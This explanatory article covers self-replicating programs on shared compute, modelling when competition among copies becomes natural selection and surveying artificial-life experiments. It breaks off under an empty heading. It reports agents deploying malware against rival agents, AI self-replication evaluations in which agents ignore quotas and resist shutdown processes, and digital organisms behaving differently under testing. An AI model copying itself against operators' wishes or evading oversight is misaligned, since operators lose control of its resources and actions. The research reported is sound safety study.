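# Selection pressure on self-replicating processes in shared computing infrastructure

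## Self-copying programs on shared computers

A self-copying program makes working copies of itself, on the same computer or on others. Every copy needs processor time and memory, most need a network connection, and on rented machines somebody has to pay. All of these resources are limited, and when many such programs share the same machines, some will leave more copies than others. If the copies inherit the traits that made the difference, the population can start to change by natural selection, as populations of animals and plants do.

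*Tapes Together Strong* (2026), a study of evolving programs, traces the subject to the mathematician John von Neumann's Universal Constructor, a formal design for a machine that copies itself from its own description. Much of the recent interest comes from AI. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) includes a note asking any AI model that reads it not to make itself evolve, because replicators that evolve become species and "species compete for resources". The note adds that a competition for chips and energy has arguably begun already. This is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends a good deal on how people allocate computers.

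### From one processor to a cloud

A program on a disk is a file. When someone runs it, the operating system (the software that manages a computer, such as Windows or Linux) reads the file into memory and starts executing it. The running program is called a process, and one file can give rise to many processes. Arpaci-Dusseau's *Introduction to Operating Systems* describes running four copies of a tiny program on a computer with a single processor. Each copy prints its own letter about once a second, and the screen fills with A, B, D, C, A, B, D, C. The processor executes one process at a time, but the operating system switches among the four so quickly that they all seem to run at once.

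Operating systems partly isolate processes from one another. A textbook from Green Tea Press explains that the system can interrupt a process at almost any moment, save its state and resume it later, and that it gives each process what looks like a private block of memory. Processes still share the disk and the network interface. A process therefore cannot ordinarily read another process's data, but it competes with other processes for these shared resources and may well run slower when they are busy.

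A virtual machine takes the separation further. It is software that behaves like a whole computer, with its own operating system, and several can run on one physical host. The *Virtual Machine (VM)* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a system that "appears to be at the disposal of a particular user" but shares the resources of a physical machine. Virtual machines run on a hypervisor, which NIST's *hypervisor* entry describes as the component that manages the guest operating systems and controls the flow of instructions between them and the hardware.

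*NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes containers, a lighter arrangement, as a way to give each application its own isolated view of an operating system that all the applications on the host share. A container starts from an image, a package of all the files the application needs. A copy of the image is placed in the container and run, and the original image doesn't change. To change the application, developers build a new image, destroy the old containers and start new ones. A person specifies how many containers should run a given image and how much memory, processing and disk each should get, and a tool called an orchestrator places them on hosts with enough capacity.

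A scheduler chooses a machine with room for each new program. (An operating system also has a scheduler, which picks the process that runs next on the processor.) In Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, programs run in pods, each made up of one or more containers that run together. For each new pod, the scheduler rules out the machines that cannot meet its needs and picks the best of the rest. If no machine fits, the pod waits.

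A quota limits the resources one user or team may use. Kubernetes' *Policies* gives the example of a cluster, a group of machines under one orchestrator, with 32 GiB of memory and 16 processor cores. Team A may use 20 GiB and 10 cores, team B may use 10 GiB and 4 cores, and the administrator keeps the rest in reserve. The system refuses any request that would take a team over its limit. Containers run without resource limits unless someone sets them. Administrators can also set quotas that add up to more than the cluster has. Resources then go to whoever requests them first, and anything already running is unaffected. Under that rule alone, a mediocre program that starts early keeps its resources even if a better one arrives later.

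A cloud applies the same methods across whole data centres. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) defines cloud computing as convenient network access to a "shared pool of configurable computing resources" that customers can take up and give back quickly. The provider pools its processors, memory, storage and network bandwidth, and reassigns them among many customers as demand changes. Customers generally do not know which machine their work is on. They can obtain capacity automatically, without dealing with a person at the provider, and the supply often looks unlimited to them, though it is finite. The provider meters what each customer uses and typically charges for it, so a customer who keeps adding copies may run out of money well before the data centre runs out of machines. Copies can therefore compete for money as well as for processor time, memory and network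 capacity. "Shared compute" refers to all such arrangements, from four processes on one processor to a public cloud.

### Replicators, malware and AI agents

A replicator is anything whose copies can themselves be copied. The replicators that matter here are programs and AI agents.

Most self-copying programs that have caused trouble so far are malware, software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on. A virus copies itself by inserting its code into other programs or files, and typically spreads when a person runs or passes on an infected one. A worm spreads from machine to machine without a person acting at each step. A botnet is a group of compromised machines controlled by one operator. Mining malware uses other people's machines without permission to earn cryptocurrency. These labels overlap, since one program can spread as a worm, add each machine to a botnet and then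 mine on it.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, instructions and memory so that it can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, over many steps. The model consists mostly of its weights, which are numbers produced by training and stored in files. Anyone with the files and a suitable computer can run the model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe how an "AI worm" could copy its weights to each machine it reaches, or download them from a public site, and then run the model there.

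An agent is misaligned if it pursues ends that its developers and operators did not intend. This is separate from whether it copies itself, since a misaligned agent may never do so and an operator may ask an agent to copy itself constantly.

### Who starts the copying

Much of the copying on shared compute is authorised and dull. A web shop gets busy, and the orchestrator starts more instances of the shop's software. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* sets out the rule, which the system applies every 15 seconds by default:

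$$\text{new number of copies} = \left\lceil \text{current number} \times \frac{\text{measured load}}{\text{target load}} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean "round up". If four copies are running at 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, the system increases the number of copies to six. Load at twice the target doubles the number of copies, up to a maximum that the operator sets. When load falls, the system removes copies after a delay, five minutes by default, to keep the number from fluctuating.

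The running instances are not replicators in the sense above, although each step multiplies their number as in a breeding population. The orchestrator makes each one from the same stored image rather than from another instance, so any change an instance picks up while running is lost when that instance ends. Authorised copying can still cause harm. Kubernetes warns that a badly configured timed task can create enough jobs to cause a denial of service, and therefore recommends a quota on the number of jobs.

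Most unauthorised copying so far has begun with a person. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm he had written onto the early internet. It copied itself onto the same machines repeatedly, until many became too slow to use.

The remaining possibility is that an AI agent starts the copying itself, against its operator's wishes. An Anthropic experiment from August 2026, reported by SecurityWeek, came close to this. Researchers gave three instances of the same Claude model the job of rewriting one shared piece of software, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. Over four hours, the agents came to treat one another as saboteurs and eventually deployed self-replicating malware against their rivals. Only the malware multiplied, though, and it is much easier for an agent to release a small self-copying program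 than to copy itself.

Authorised copying can be hard to distinguish from copying an agent does on its own initiative. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself (weights, application code and the software environment it runs in) on other machines without human supervision. One of its tests gives agents the task of balancing load across a service, which is a good reason to start more copies, as an autoscaler does. The framework treats this as dangerous when agents go on to disregard quotas or instructions not to proliferate. A second test adds an automated process that periodically shuts down copies to reclaim resources. This is routine in a cluster, but it is an obstacle for an agent told to keep a service running. Starting a copy can be technically identical in all of these situations, and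 a machine's activity records may not show whether the operator allowed it.

Copying speed does not distinguish self-replicating programs from ordinary services either. By default, Kubernetes lets an overloaded service double its number of copies every 15 seconds, while Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator on cheap household devices to take days to double.

### What the evidence can cover

This section concerns populations of misaligned agents that copy themselves across shared compute, against the wishes of the people who run it, for long enough that selection could change them. There is no such population to study. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The evidence has to come from similar cases that each lack some important feature.

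Artificial life research studies evolution by letting simple programs multiply in worlds simulated on a computer. In *Tapes Together Strong*, the programs must evolve the ability to copy themselves from scratch, using a finite supply of energy to compute, interact and reproduce. They gain energy by solving tasks together, and the self-copying programs that arise converge on strategies that do not destroy their partners. Researchers can run such experiments for many generations and repeat them. But they also choose the instructions, the resources needed to make a copy and the size of the world, and the programs are confined to that world, where no administrator is trying to delete them.

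*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a simulation in which twenty language model agents answer arithmetic problems for money. When an agent goes bankrupt, the simulation replaces it with a new one whose instructions are an altered copy of a successful agent's. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. This is evidence that instructions can evolve under competition, but the simulation does all the copying, so the result doesn't show whether agents can copy themselves.

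Unlike artificial life, malware spreads across real machines, with owners and defenders who fight back. It has done so for decades, so there are records of how fast it moves and what stops it. But it is an imperfect guide to selection, because people write it. When a new version does better than the old one, a programmer probably improved it, so the history of malware resembles product development more than evolution. Malware is also much smaller than a large language model. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts said that moving such a model means transferring hundreds of gigabytes, which would likely show up as suspicious traffic on a monitored company network.

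That objection is a good one against large models but weaker against small ones. Small models are easy to move, though they also make mistakes easily. Saxton installed a 768-megabyte model on a cheap home computer with 4 GB of memory and gave it a list of the three devices it was allowed to control, but it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. Zhou and Freeman ran a larger model, with 26 billion weights, across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a reply of a hundred tokens would take over four minutes.

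Tests of AI agents examine the relevant kind of program. Agents have copied themselves in some of these tests, but almost always in environments that researchers built for the purpose. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* noted that the servers in one such study contained deliberately placed vulnerabilities. Zhou and Freeman call the results of one of their own tests an upper bound because the target devices required no authentication.

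Other tests measure the component abilities separately. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of tasks that covers four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there for long periods. Britain's AI Security Institute, which published the work, used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it could. It said that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but that a model that can do them all might still fail to put them together. In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman found a similar problem in models of up to 30 billion weights, which could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would overcome this by the end of the year if they kept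 improving at their past rate.

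## When competition for computing resources counts as natural selection

Programs can multiply, compete and crowd one another off a machine without natural selection taking place. The usual test for natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must differ (variation), different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproductive success), and parents that contribute more to later generations must tend to have offspring that do the same (heredity). The population evolves as long as all three conditions hold.

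The list doesn't include genes, or even life. Lewontin cites experiments in which strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, multiplied in a simple mixture with the help of an enzyme. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so resistance gave no advantage. Similarly, needing little memory gives a program no advantage on machines with memory to spare.

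Lewontin did not require scarcity for natural selection. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007) looks for counterexamples to such lists. Two types might both reproduce by splitting in two, one every day and the other every second day. Every individual has exactly two offspring, yet after ten days one fast individual has become 1,024 and one slow individual 32. So the rate of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. Inheritance can also work against selection. If larger programs copied themselves more often but their copies came out slightly smaller, the two effects could cancel and leave the population unchanged. Godfrey-Smith settles on the looser summary that a population changes by natural selection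 when its members differ, the differences cause some to reproduce faster, and offspring inherit the differences.

### Growth, accident and design

Growth alone does not count as natural selection. When an autoscaler expands a web shop from four identical instances to forty, the population grows but its make-up stays the same.

Deletion alone is a borderline case of natural selection. If an administrator deletes every program above a certain size, the average program becomes smaller, though nothing has reproduced. Godfrey-Smith regards such culling as part of natural selection but not enough by itself, since the survivors must also copy themselves and pass on their small size.

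Accidents can produce changes that look like selection. Suppose two versions of a program differ only in a code comment, which has no effect when the program runs. If a power failure happens to hit the machines that hold most copies of one version, the other becomes more common. Biologists call this drift. On Godfrey-Smith's account, a trait is under selection only if it helped cause the difference in reproduction, and the comment did not.

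When two versions have identical copying and removal rates, one eventually displaces the other through drift, and a version that starts with a tenth of the copies has about a one in ten chance of winning. A single takeover is therefore weak evidence of selection. Repeated trials are better evidence, since luck would produce different winners across runs. Even a consistent win doesn't show which of the winner's traits caused it, because a useless comment will spread if it is in the faster program.

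Deliberate design can be hard to separate from selection. If a programmer writes a new version and replaces every old copy with it, the population changes because somebody decided it should. But if people keep the versions they like and copy those with small changes, all of Lewontin's conditions can hold. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on whether evolution will make AI systems selfish, point out that the conditions do not specify where variation comes from or why some variants reproduce more. Breeding dogs for meekness and obedience, for example, also counts as selection.

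Human control changes which traits are likely to spread. Breeders spread the traits they want, but when a population copies itself unsupervised, the traits that spread are those that lead to more surviving copies. Boudry and Friederich borrow the criterion biologists use to tell domesticated animals from feral ones, which is whether people control their reproduction. That criterion seems right for software too.

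### A model of copies competing for slots

Mallet argues in *The struggle for existence* (2012) that natural selection and competition between populations are the same thing, because both depend entirely on differences in growth per individual. If so, a simple model of population growth can show which of two programs will spread.

Suppose a cluster has $K$ slots, each with room for one copy of a program. $N_i$ is the number of copies of variant $i$, and $N$ is the total number of copies of all variants. Then

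$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = N_i\left[b_i\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)-d_i\right]$$

The left side is the rate at which variant $i$ gains or loses copies. On the right, the copying rate $b_i$ is the number of times an hour that each copy tries to place a new copy in a random slot. An attempt succeeds only if the slot is free, which has a probability of $1-N/K$. Existing copies disappear at the removal rate $d_i$ because of crashes, unpaid bills or deletion by administrators. Mallet derives the same equation for birds that compete for nest boxes, where a young bird survives only if it lands on an empty box.

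A copy with removal rate $d$ lasts $1/d$ hours on average. While slots are plentiful it makes $b$ new copies an hour, so over its lifetime it makes

$$R = \frac{b}{d}$$

If the reproduction number $R$ is below 1, copies disappear faster than they replace themselves, and the lineage dwindles even if every other slot is free. If $R$ is exactly 1, a copy can replace itself only while all the other slots are empty, and its own relatives soon fill some of them. A lineage can therefore last only if $R$ is above 1. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) reports that only a small fraction of the computer viruses known at the time had appeared in real incidents, partly because many fell below this threshold.

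A lineage with $R$ above 1 can still die out, since its first few copies may disappear by chance. If it starts from one copy in an empty system, it dies out with probability $1/R$, or one half when $R$ is 2.

Suppose $K = 1{,}000$ and there are two variants. Variant A has $b = 0.50$ and $d = 0.25$ per hour, so its copies last four hours on average and its $R$ is $0.50/0.25 = 2$. Variant B copies itself more slowly, with $b = 0.30$ and $d = 0.10$ per hour, but its copies last ten hours on average and its $R$ is $0.30/0.10 = 3$.

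In an empty system $N/K$ is close to zero, so the growth rate is $b-d$. That gives 0.25 per hour for A and 0.20 for B, so A doubles in about 2.8 hours and B in about 3.5.

A variant alone in the system stops growing when copying just balances removal, that is, when $b(1-N/K)=d$. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N = K\left(1-\frac{1}{R}\right)$$

For A this is $1{,}000 \times (1-1/2) = 500$ copies, and for B it is $1{,}000 \times (1-1/3)$, or about 667. Neither variant fills the system, because A needs half the slots free to replace the copies it loses, and B needs a third.

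When both are present, they face the same shortage of free slots. Putting different values of $N$ into the equation gives their hourly growth rates:

| Slots in use | Growth rate of A | Growth rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| 250 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| 500 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 667 | −0.083 | 0 |

A grows faster until 250 slots are in use, and B does better from then on. Above 500 slots, A shrinks while B still grows. If each starts with ten copies, A has 120 copies and B has 81 after 12 hours. B catches up after about 26 hours, when each has about 258 copies, and A drops below one copy after about 112 hours.

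*Some simple rules for estimating reproduction numbers* (2018) tests whether a newcomer can invade by multiplying its $R$ by the share of hosts that are still free. For B arriving among 500 copies of A, the result is $3 \times 1/2 = 1.5$, so B can spread. For A arriving among 667 copies of B, the result is $2 \times 1/3$, or about 0.67, so A dies out. Although B is the better competitor, a single copy of B arriving among those 500 copies of A still has a two in three chance of leaving no lasting lineage because of bad luck at the start.

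### Competitive exclusion and its exceptions

B's victory does not depend on the starting numbers. Divide each variant's growth rate by its own $b$, and the term for free slots becomes the same for both. Subtract one from the other and that term disappears:

$$\frac{1}{b_A}\frac{d\ln N_A}{dt}-\frac{1}{b_B}\frac{d\ln N_B}{dt}=\frac{1}{R_B}-\frac{1}{R_A}=-\frac{1}{6}$$

Here $d\ln N/dt$ is a variant's growth rate per copy. After this weighting, A's growth rate per copy is always lower than B's by the same amount. B cannot grow forever in 1,000 slots, so A must shrink towards zero.

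Biologists call this competitive exclusion. *Multi-strain virus dynamics with mutations* (2007) proves that, among any number of virus strains that infect the same kind of cell, the strain with the highest reproduction number outcompetes the others if it is present at the start. That strain also leaves the fewest cells uninfected, just as B leaves the fewest free slots.

Exclusion requires turnover, because if nothing removes copies, whichever variant fills the slots first keeps them, as under a first-come quota. Exclusion also depends on four assumptions that real computers often violate.

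The model has one shared resource. If A runs short of memory while B runs short of network capacity, each variant mostly limits its own growth, and both can persist. The same may happen if a machine already running one variant can still accept the other. Gavish (2024), in *Revisiting the exclusion principle in epidemiology at its ultimate limit*, studied diseases in which infection with one strain gives only partial protection against another. Gavish found that, under broad conditions, two strains can settle at comparable levels even when one spreads far more easily.

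Another assumption is even mixing, which means that a new copy is equally likely to land on any slot. In practice, copies spread along connections. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, mapped the address books that e-mail viruses use to find their next victims. On a network, the threshold depends on the pattern of links as well as on the rates. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows that a small outbreak stays small if the cure rate divided by the infection rate exceeds the network's spectral radius, which is ten if every machine has ten links.

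The model also assumes the same conditions everywhere, but conditions differ from place to place. *Competition-exclusion and coexistence in a two-strain SIS epidemic model in patchy environments* (2023) describes patches in which different strains have the higher reproduction number. With no movement between patches, each strain wins where it does best, and both survive overall. Mallet studied two butterfly species in Ecuador that are divided in a similar way. One lives in drier upland forest and the other in rainforest, and they meet in a zone only about 5 km wide. Two different programs could likewise both survive on two clouds with different rules.

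Finally, the example assumes that the rates are constant. If administrators concentrate on whichever variant is most common, a rare variant is removed at a lower rate and may never disappear. Timing also matters. If administrators clear the system every 12 hours but miss 20 copies at random, the total in this example never climbs back to 250, so A always grows faster than B and gradually displaces it.

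### Exploiting a host hard or keeping it

A and B represent two strategies for using a host machine. A program that takes most of the processor time may copy itself faster, but it also slows the machine, so the owner is more likely to notice and remove it. A program that takes less copies itself more slowly but lasts longer. Biologists describe the same trade-off in parasites, where faster transmission often comes with more harm to the host. The strategy with the largest $b-d$ does best in an empty system, while the one with the largest $b/d$ does best in a full one. If faster copying carried no extra risk of removal, the faster program would do best in both.

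Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics*, tested this with a virus that infects bacteria. The ordinary virus can lie dormant inside a bacterium, while a virulent mutant tends to multiply at once and burst the cell. The mutant did much better early in the epidemic and then lost ground as uninfected bacteria became scarce. This matches A and B closely, except that a dormant virus also gets copied whenever its host divides, a second route that the slot model lacks. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies*, which reports a later experiment with the same virus, found that the virulent strain did relatively worse as the environment became more structured. When spread is local, close relatives compete for the same few hosts.

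In this model, a clean-up too weak to eliminate both variants could leave a smaller population of more aggressive programs. Suppose it adds 0.15 per hour to both removal rates. A's reproduction number falls from 2 to $0.50/0.40 = 1.25$, and B's falls from 3 to $0.30/0.25 = 1.2$. There are fewer copies overall, but A, the harsher variant, now outcompetes B. If the clean-up adds 0.25 per hour or more, neither variant can persist.

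### Sorting and cumulative adaptation

Programs A and B never change. B spreads because it was the better of two programs that already existed, which is sorting. It is also selection, because the difference between them is inherited, but it is limited selection that stops when A is gone. Cumulative adaptation needs a continuing supply of new variants.

Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* separates explanations of why some variants are common from explanations of how a variant came to exist at all. He argues that selection, along with mutation, contributes to the second kind of explanation as well as the first, because selection multiplies the copies in which the next useful change can occur.

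In the slot model, suppose a much better program differs from B by two changes, each of which occurs by accident once in 100,000 copyings. A population of 667 copies of B makes about 67 successful new copies an hour. If both changes had to occur in the same copying, the average wait would be about 17,000 years. If one change is useful on its own and has already spread through the population, the average wait for the other is about 1,500 hours, or two months.

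Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because, although some leave more copies than others, nothing supplies new variation. Computers copy files so accurately that accidental changes are rare, and most that do occur are probably harmful or useless.

Godfrey-Smith deals with marginal cases by treating "Darwinian" as a matter of degree. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011), a set of reviews by Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, the philosopher Daniel Dennett discusses five of the dimensions on which populations can vary. One is how faithfully offspring inherit traits, because if copying is too inaccurate, improvements disappear faster than they build up. This is harder to judge for AI agents than for files, because an agent's instructions and memory can change between copies. Another dimension is the amount of variation,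 which is low in most viruses.

Competition over reproduction is a matter of degree too. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* treats it as a core feature of the clearest cases of selection. That fits poorly with Lewontin's example of bacteria in surplus broth, but *Evolution and Natural Selection* suggests why scarcity matters. When rabbits first spread across Australia, the fittest multiplied, but so did many of the less fit. One type's gain has to be another's loss only when space or food runs short. An idle cloud would be like Australia when rabbits first spread there, and a full one would be like the slot model above 500.

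The remaining two dimensions are how much a program's success depends on traits its copies inherit and how easily it can be improved in small steps. If a program succeeds because of an early start or a lucky location, the result is closer to drift. A lineage can also stay stuck with a poor design, however many copies it makes, if almost every small change to a program breaks it.

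## What evolved in artificial life experiments

Artificial life researchers avoid this fragility by inventing computers on which an altered program often still runs. They start self-copying programs on such a computer, introduce random errors, and let the copies compete for processor time and memory. All of Lewontin's conditions then hold. A run can last thousands of generations, long enough for cumulative adaptation as well as sorting.

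### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built the best-known of these worlds, Tierra, at the University of Delaware around 1990. His paper *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* treats processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their living space.

A run begins with one program, 80 instructions long, in a memory that holds about 60,000 instructions. The program finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, and requests a free block of that size from the operating system. It copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and then splits off the copy, which gets its own simulated processor. The first program takes 839 steps to do all this the first time. A "slicer" gives each program a short turn in rotation. After a total of about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs fill the memory to 80%, and a "reaper" starts deleting programs to free space. New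 programs join the bottom of the reaper's queue, and it deletes from the top. Programs that make errors move up, so defective ones tend to be deleted first, but sound ones also reach the top as they age.

Variation comes from random bit changes. The system flips one bit in memory about every 10,000 steps, and one bit in a new copy for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At those rates, copying errors alone alter roughly 3 to 8% of the ancestor's copies.

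Ray designed the machine language to tolerate flipped bits. It has only 32 instructions and none includes a number, so flipping a bit in an instruction always produces another valid one. To jump, a program searches nearby memory for a matching pattern of marker instructions instead of using an exact address, much as a molecule binds to a surface of the right shape. The operating system prevents programs from overwriting one another, but any program can read and run another's code.

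That last rule made parasites possible, and they usually appeared within the first few million steps. A single flipped bit can turn the marker for the ancestor's copying code into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, which leaves out the copying code. When its offspring search for copying code, they find a neighbour's and run that. In Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), Ray compared this to "a person reading a newspaper from over your shoulder". The parasite has an advantage over its hosts because it has less to copy, but it also needs them. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying code within reach, and their failed searches move them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

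Hosts 79 instructions long then evolved resistance. A 45-instruction parasite coexisted indefinitely with the original ancestor, but when Ray put one between two of the resistant hosts, its descendants soon died out. Later a 51-instruction parasite appeared that could live off the resistant hosts. Ray tested fourteen other 51-instruction parasites, and none of them could.

The next programs to spread exploited the parasites. One was 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, but differed from it in 19 places. When a parasite ran this program's copying code, the code replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with the program's own. From then on, the parasite's processor copied that program instead of the parasite. Programs like this drove the parasites extinct. Programs of 61 instructions followed. They passed control back and forth, so they could copy themselves only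 next to similar programs. Finally, 27-instruction cheats appeared between these cooperating programs and captured control as it passed. The whole sequence took about a billion steps.

Programs also became more efficient. The smallest, at 22 instructions, copied itself in 146 steps, while the ancestor needed 5.75 times as many. In a run of 15 billion steps, one lineage evolved a loop that copied three instructions on each pass instead of one, a technique programmers call loop unrolling.

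### Avida

In Avida, a later system, programs can earn extra processor time by solving logic problems. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complicated ability evolves. Each population began as 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but solve none of the problems. This was the maximum population, so every new program replaced either its parent or one of eight neighbours. Copying was much less accurate than in Tierra. At the published error rates, only about 80% of the ancestor's copies would be exact.

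The hardest of the nine problems, EQU, requires a program to compare two 32-bit strings and mark every position where they agree. Solving one of the easiest problems doubled a program's speed, and solving EQU multiplied it by 32. When all nine were rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU was rewarded, none of 50 did, although those populations produced more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). No particular simpler problem was essential, since EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations when the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two simpler problems.

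Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, and 35 of the program's 60 instructions were necessary for it. The previous mutation had destroyed a simpler ability and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed it. So a lineage can pass through an occasional harmful change, provided enough of the other steps are beneficial by themselves. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a two-part improvement came far sooner if one part was useful alone, although in Avida the researchers chose which steps to reward.

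In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) removed the larger rewards for harder problems and added parasites. A parasite could infect a host only if both could solve at least one of the same problems, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them, apparently because parasites accumulated abilities. Many could solve four or five problems, so they could still infect older types of host. A host could not escape by going back to an old solution, and most of the remaining new ones were harder.

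Zaman and colleagues also replayed the parasites recorded in earlier runs, so that the parasites changed over time but did not respond to the hosts. Host complexity rose, but by less than when both sides were evolving. Defenders of real computers who keep adapting to replicators could exert a similar pressure, though only on replicators that vary enough to respond.

The mutation rate can also determine which program wins. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the leading program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then made each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the slower program won when the rate was high enough.

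A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let $w$ be a program's copying rate and $m$ the average number of harmful changes in each copy. If those changes occur independently, the share of copies with none is $e^{-m}$, so the program produces sound copies at the rate

$$w\,e^{-m}$$

Suppose a fast program has $w = 1.5$ and $m = 0.1$, and a slower but sturdier one has $w = 1$ and $m = 0.02$. The fast program leads, 1.36 to 0.98. If errors become eight times as common, $m$ rises to 0.8 for the fast program and 0.16 for the slow one, and the slow program leads, 0.85 to 0.67. Caltech, where several of the researchers worked, described the faster programs as occupying a "high and narrow peak". The slower programs occupy a lower but flatter area, where a mutation does less damage.

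Digital organisms in one Avida experiment also evolved to behave differently when a researcher was testing them, as *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts.

### Replicators from random programs

A person wrote the first replicator in both Tierra and Avida. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) investigated whether one could arise without anyone writing it. They filled a memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes and treated each as a program, in a language where only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The system repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the combined program, and split it in two again. Running it could rewrite either half. Although nothing rewarded copying, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

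When the researchers switched off random mutation and fixed the order of the pairings, replicators took over in about half of the runs. They concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another, and less because of random mutation.

In July 2026 some of the same researchers revised that conclusion. The 2024 study had detected replicators only after they had taken over, by measuring how well the whole population compressed. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test for single programs, which let them time the first replicator in each run. It appeared after about 5 million programs on average when programs interacted, about 29 million when the researchers drew completely random strings, and only about 94,000 when they drew random strings from a mix richer in useful bytes. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find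 a replicator, but it is necessary for a takeover, because a program can't spread without interacting with others.

Even a working replicator often fails to spread. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed a hand-written replicator among random programs, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. Other programs can overwrite the first few copies before there are enough for the replicator to survive, much as a new lineage in the slot model can die out by chance.

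The choice of programming language made a large difference. In a version of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in nearly every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with just one instruction, the researchers saw no takeover after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, probably too long to arise by chance, though SUBLEQ replicators spread well once someone inserted one.

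### Core War and language models as a source of mutations

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors compete in one shared memory, typically 8,000 cells arranged in a ring. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash. Some warriors scatter crash-causing instructions around the memory, some search for opponents before attacking, and some copy themselves to many locations.

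People have tried to evolve warriors by random mutation for decades, but have mostly succeeded only in small memories. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, propose the changes instead. Their system asks the model to improve a warrior, runs the result in battle, and keeps it if it does better than the current best of its type. Without this selection, a warrior the model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of human-written warriors on average. After 1,000 rounds of changes against each of 294 human warriors, the evolved warriors could collectively beat or tie with 96.3% of the human warriors. Most were specialists, however, and a single one could beat or tie with only 27.9% on average.

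Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 longer contests in which each new warrior had to defeat the earlier champions. The warriors became better all-rounders, measured against 317 human-written programs they had not faced before. Warriors from separate runs also began to behave more alike, though their code remained just as different. There were 77% fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A when each new warrior faced all the earlier champions instead of only the latest.

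Evolving warriors this way is closer to breeding than to natural selection, because the search program selects which warriors to keep and copies them. Warriors may also copy themselves during a battle, but only as a tactic for winning it.

### Evolution without a set objective

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated more than 60,000 agents on a grid of over a million cells, without giving them a score or goal. Each agent had its own small neural network and had to find water, energy and a building material called biomass. An agent with enough to spare could produce an offspring, which inherited the parent's network with a little random noise added to the weights.

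Agents with a compass sense evolved long trips inland for food and back to the water, and those with vision evolved better foraging and attacking. Both results were more reliable in larger worlds. Aaron Walsman, who led the work at Harvard, explains that a larger population is "less likely to get wiped out by something pathological early on" (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*). The designers supplied reproduction as an action, so these agents could evolve when to copy themselves but not how.

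### Which findings recur

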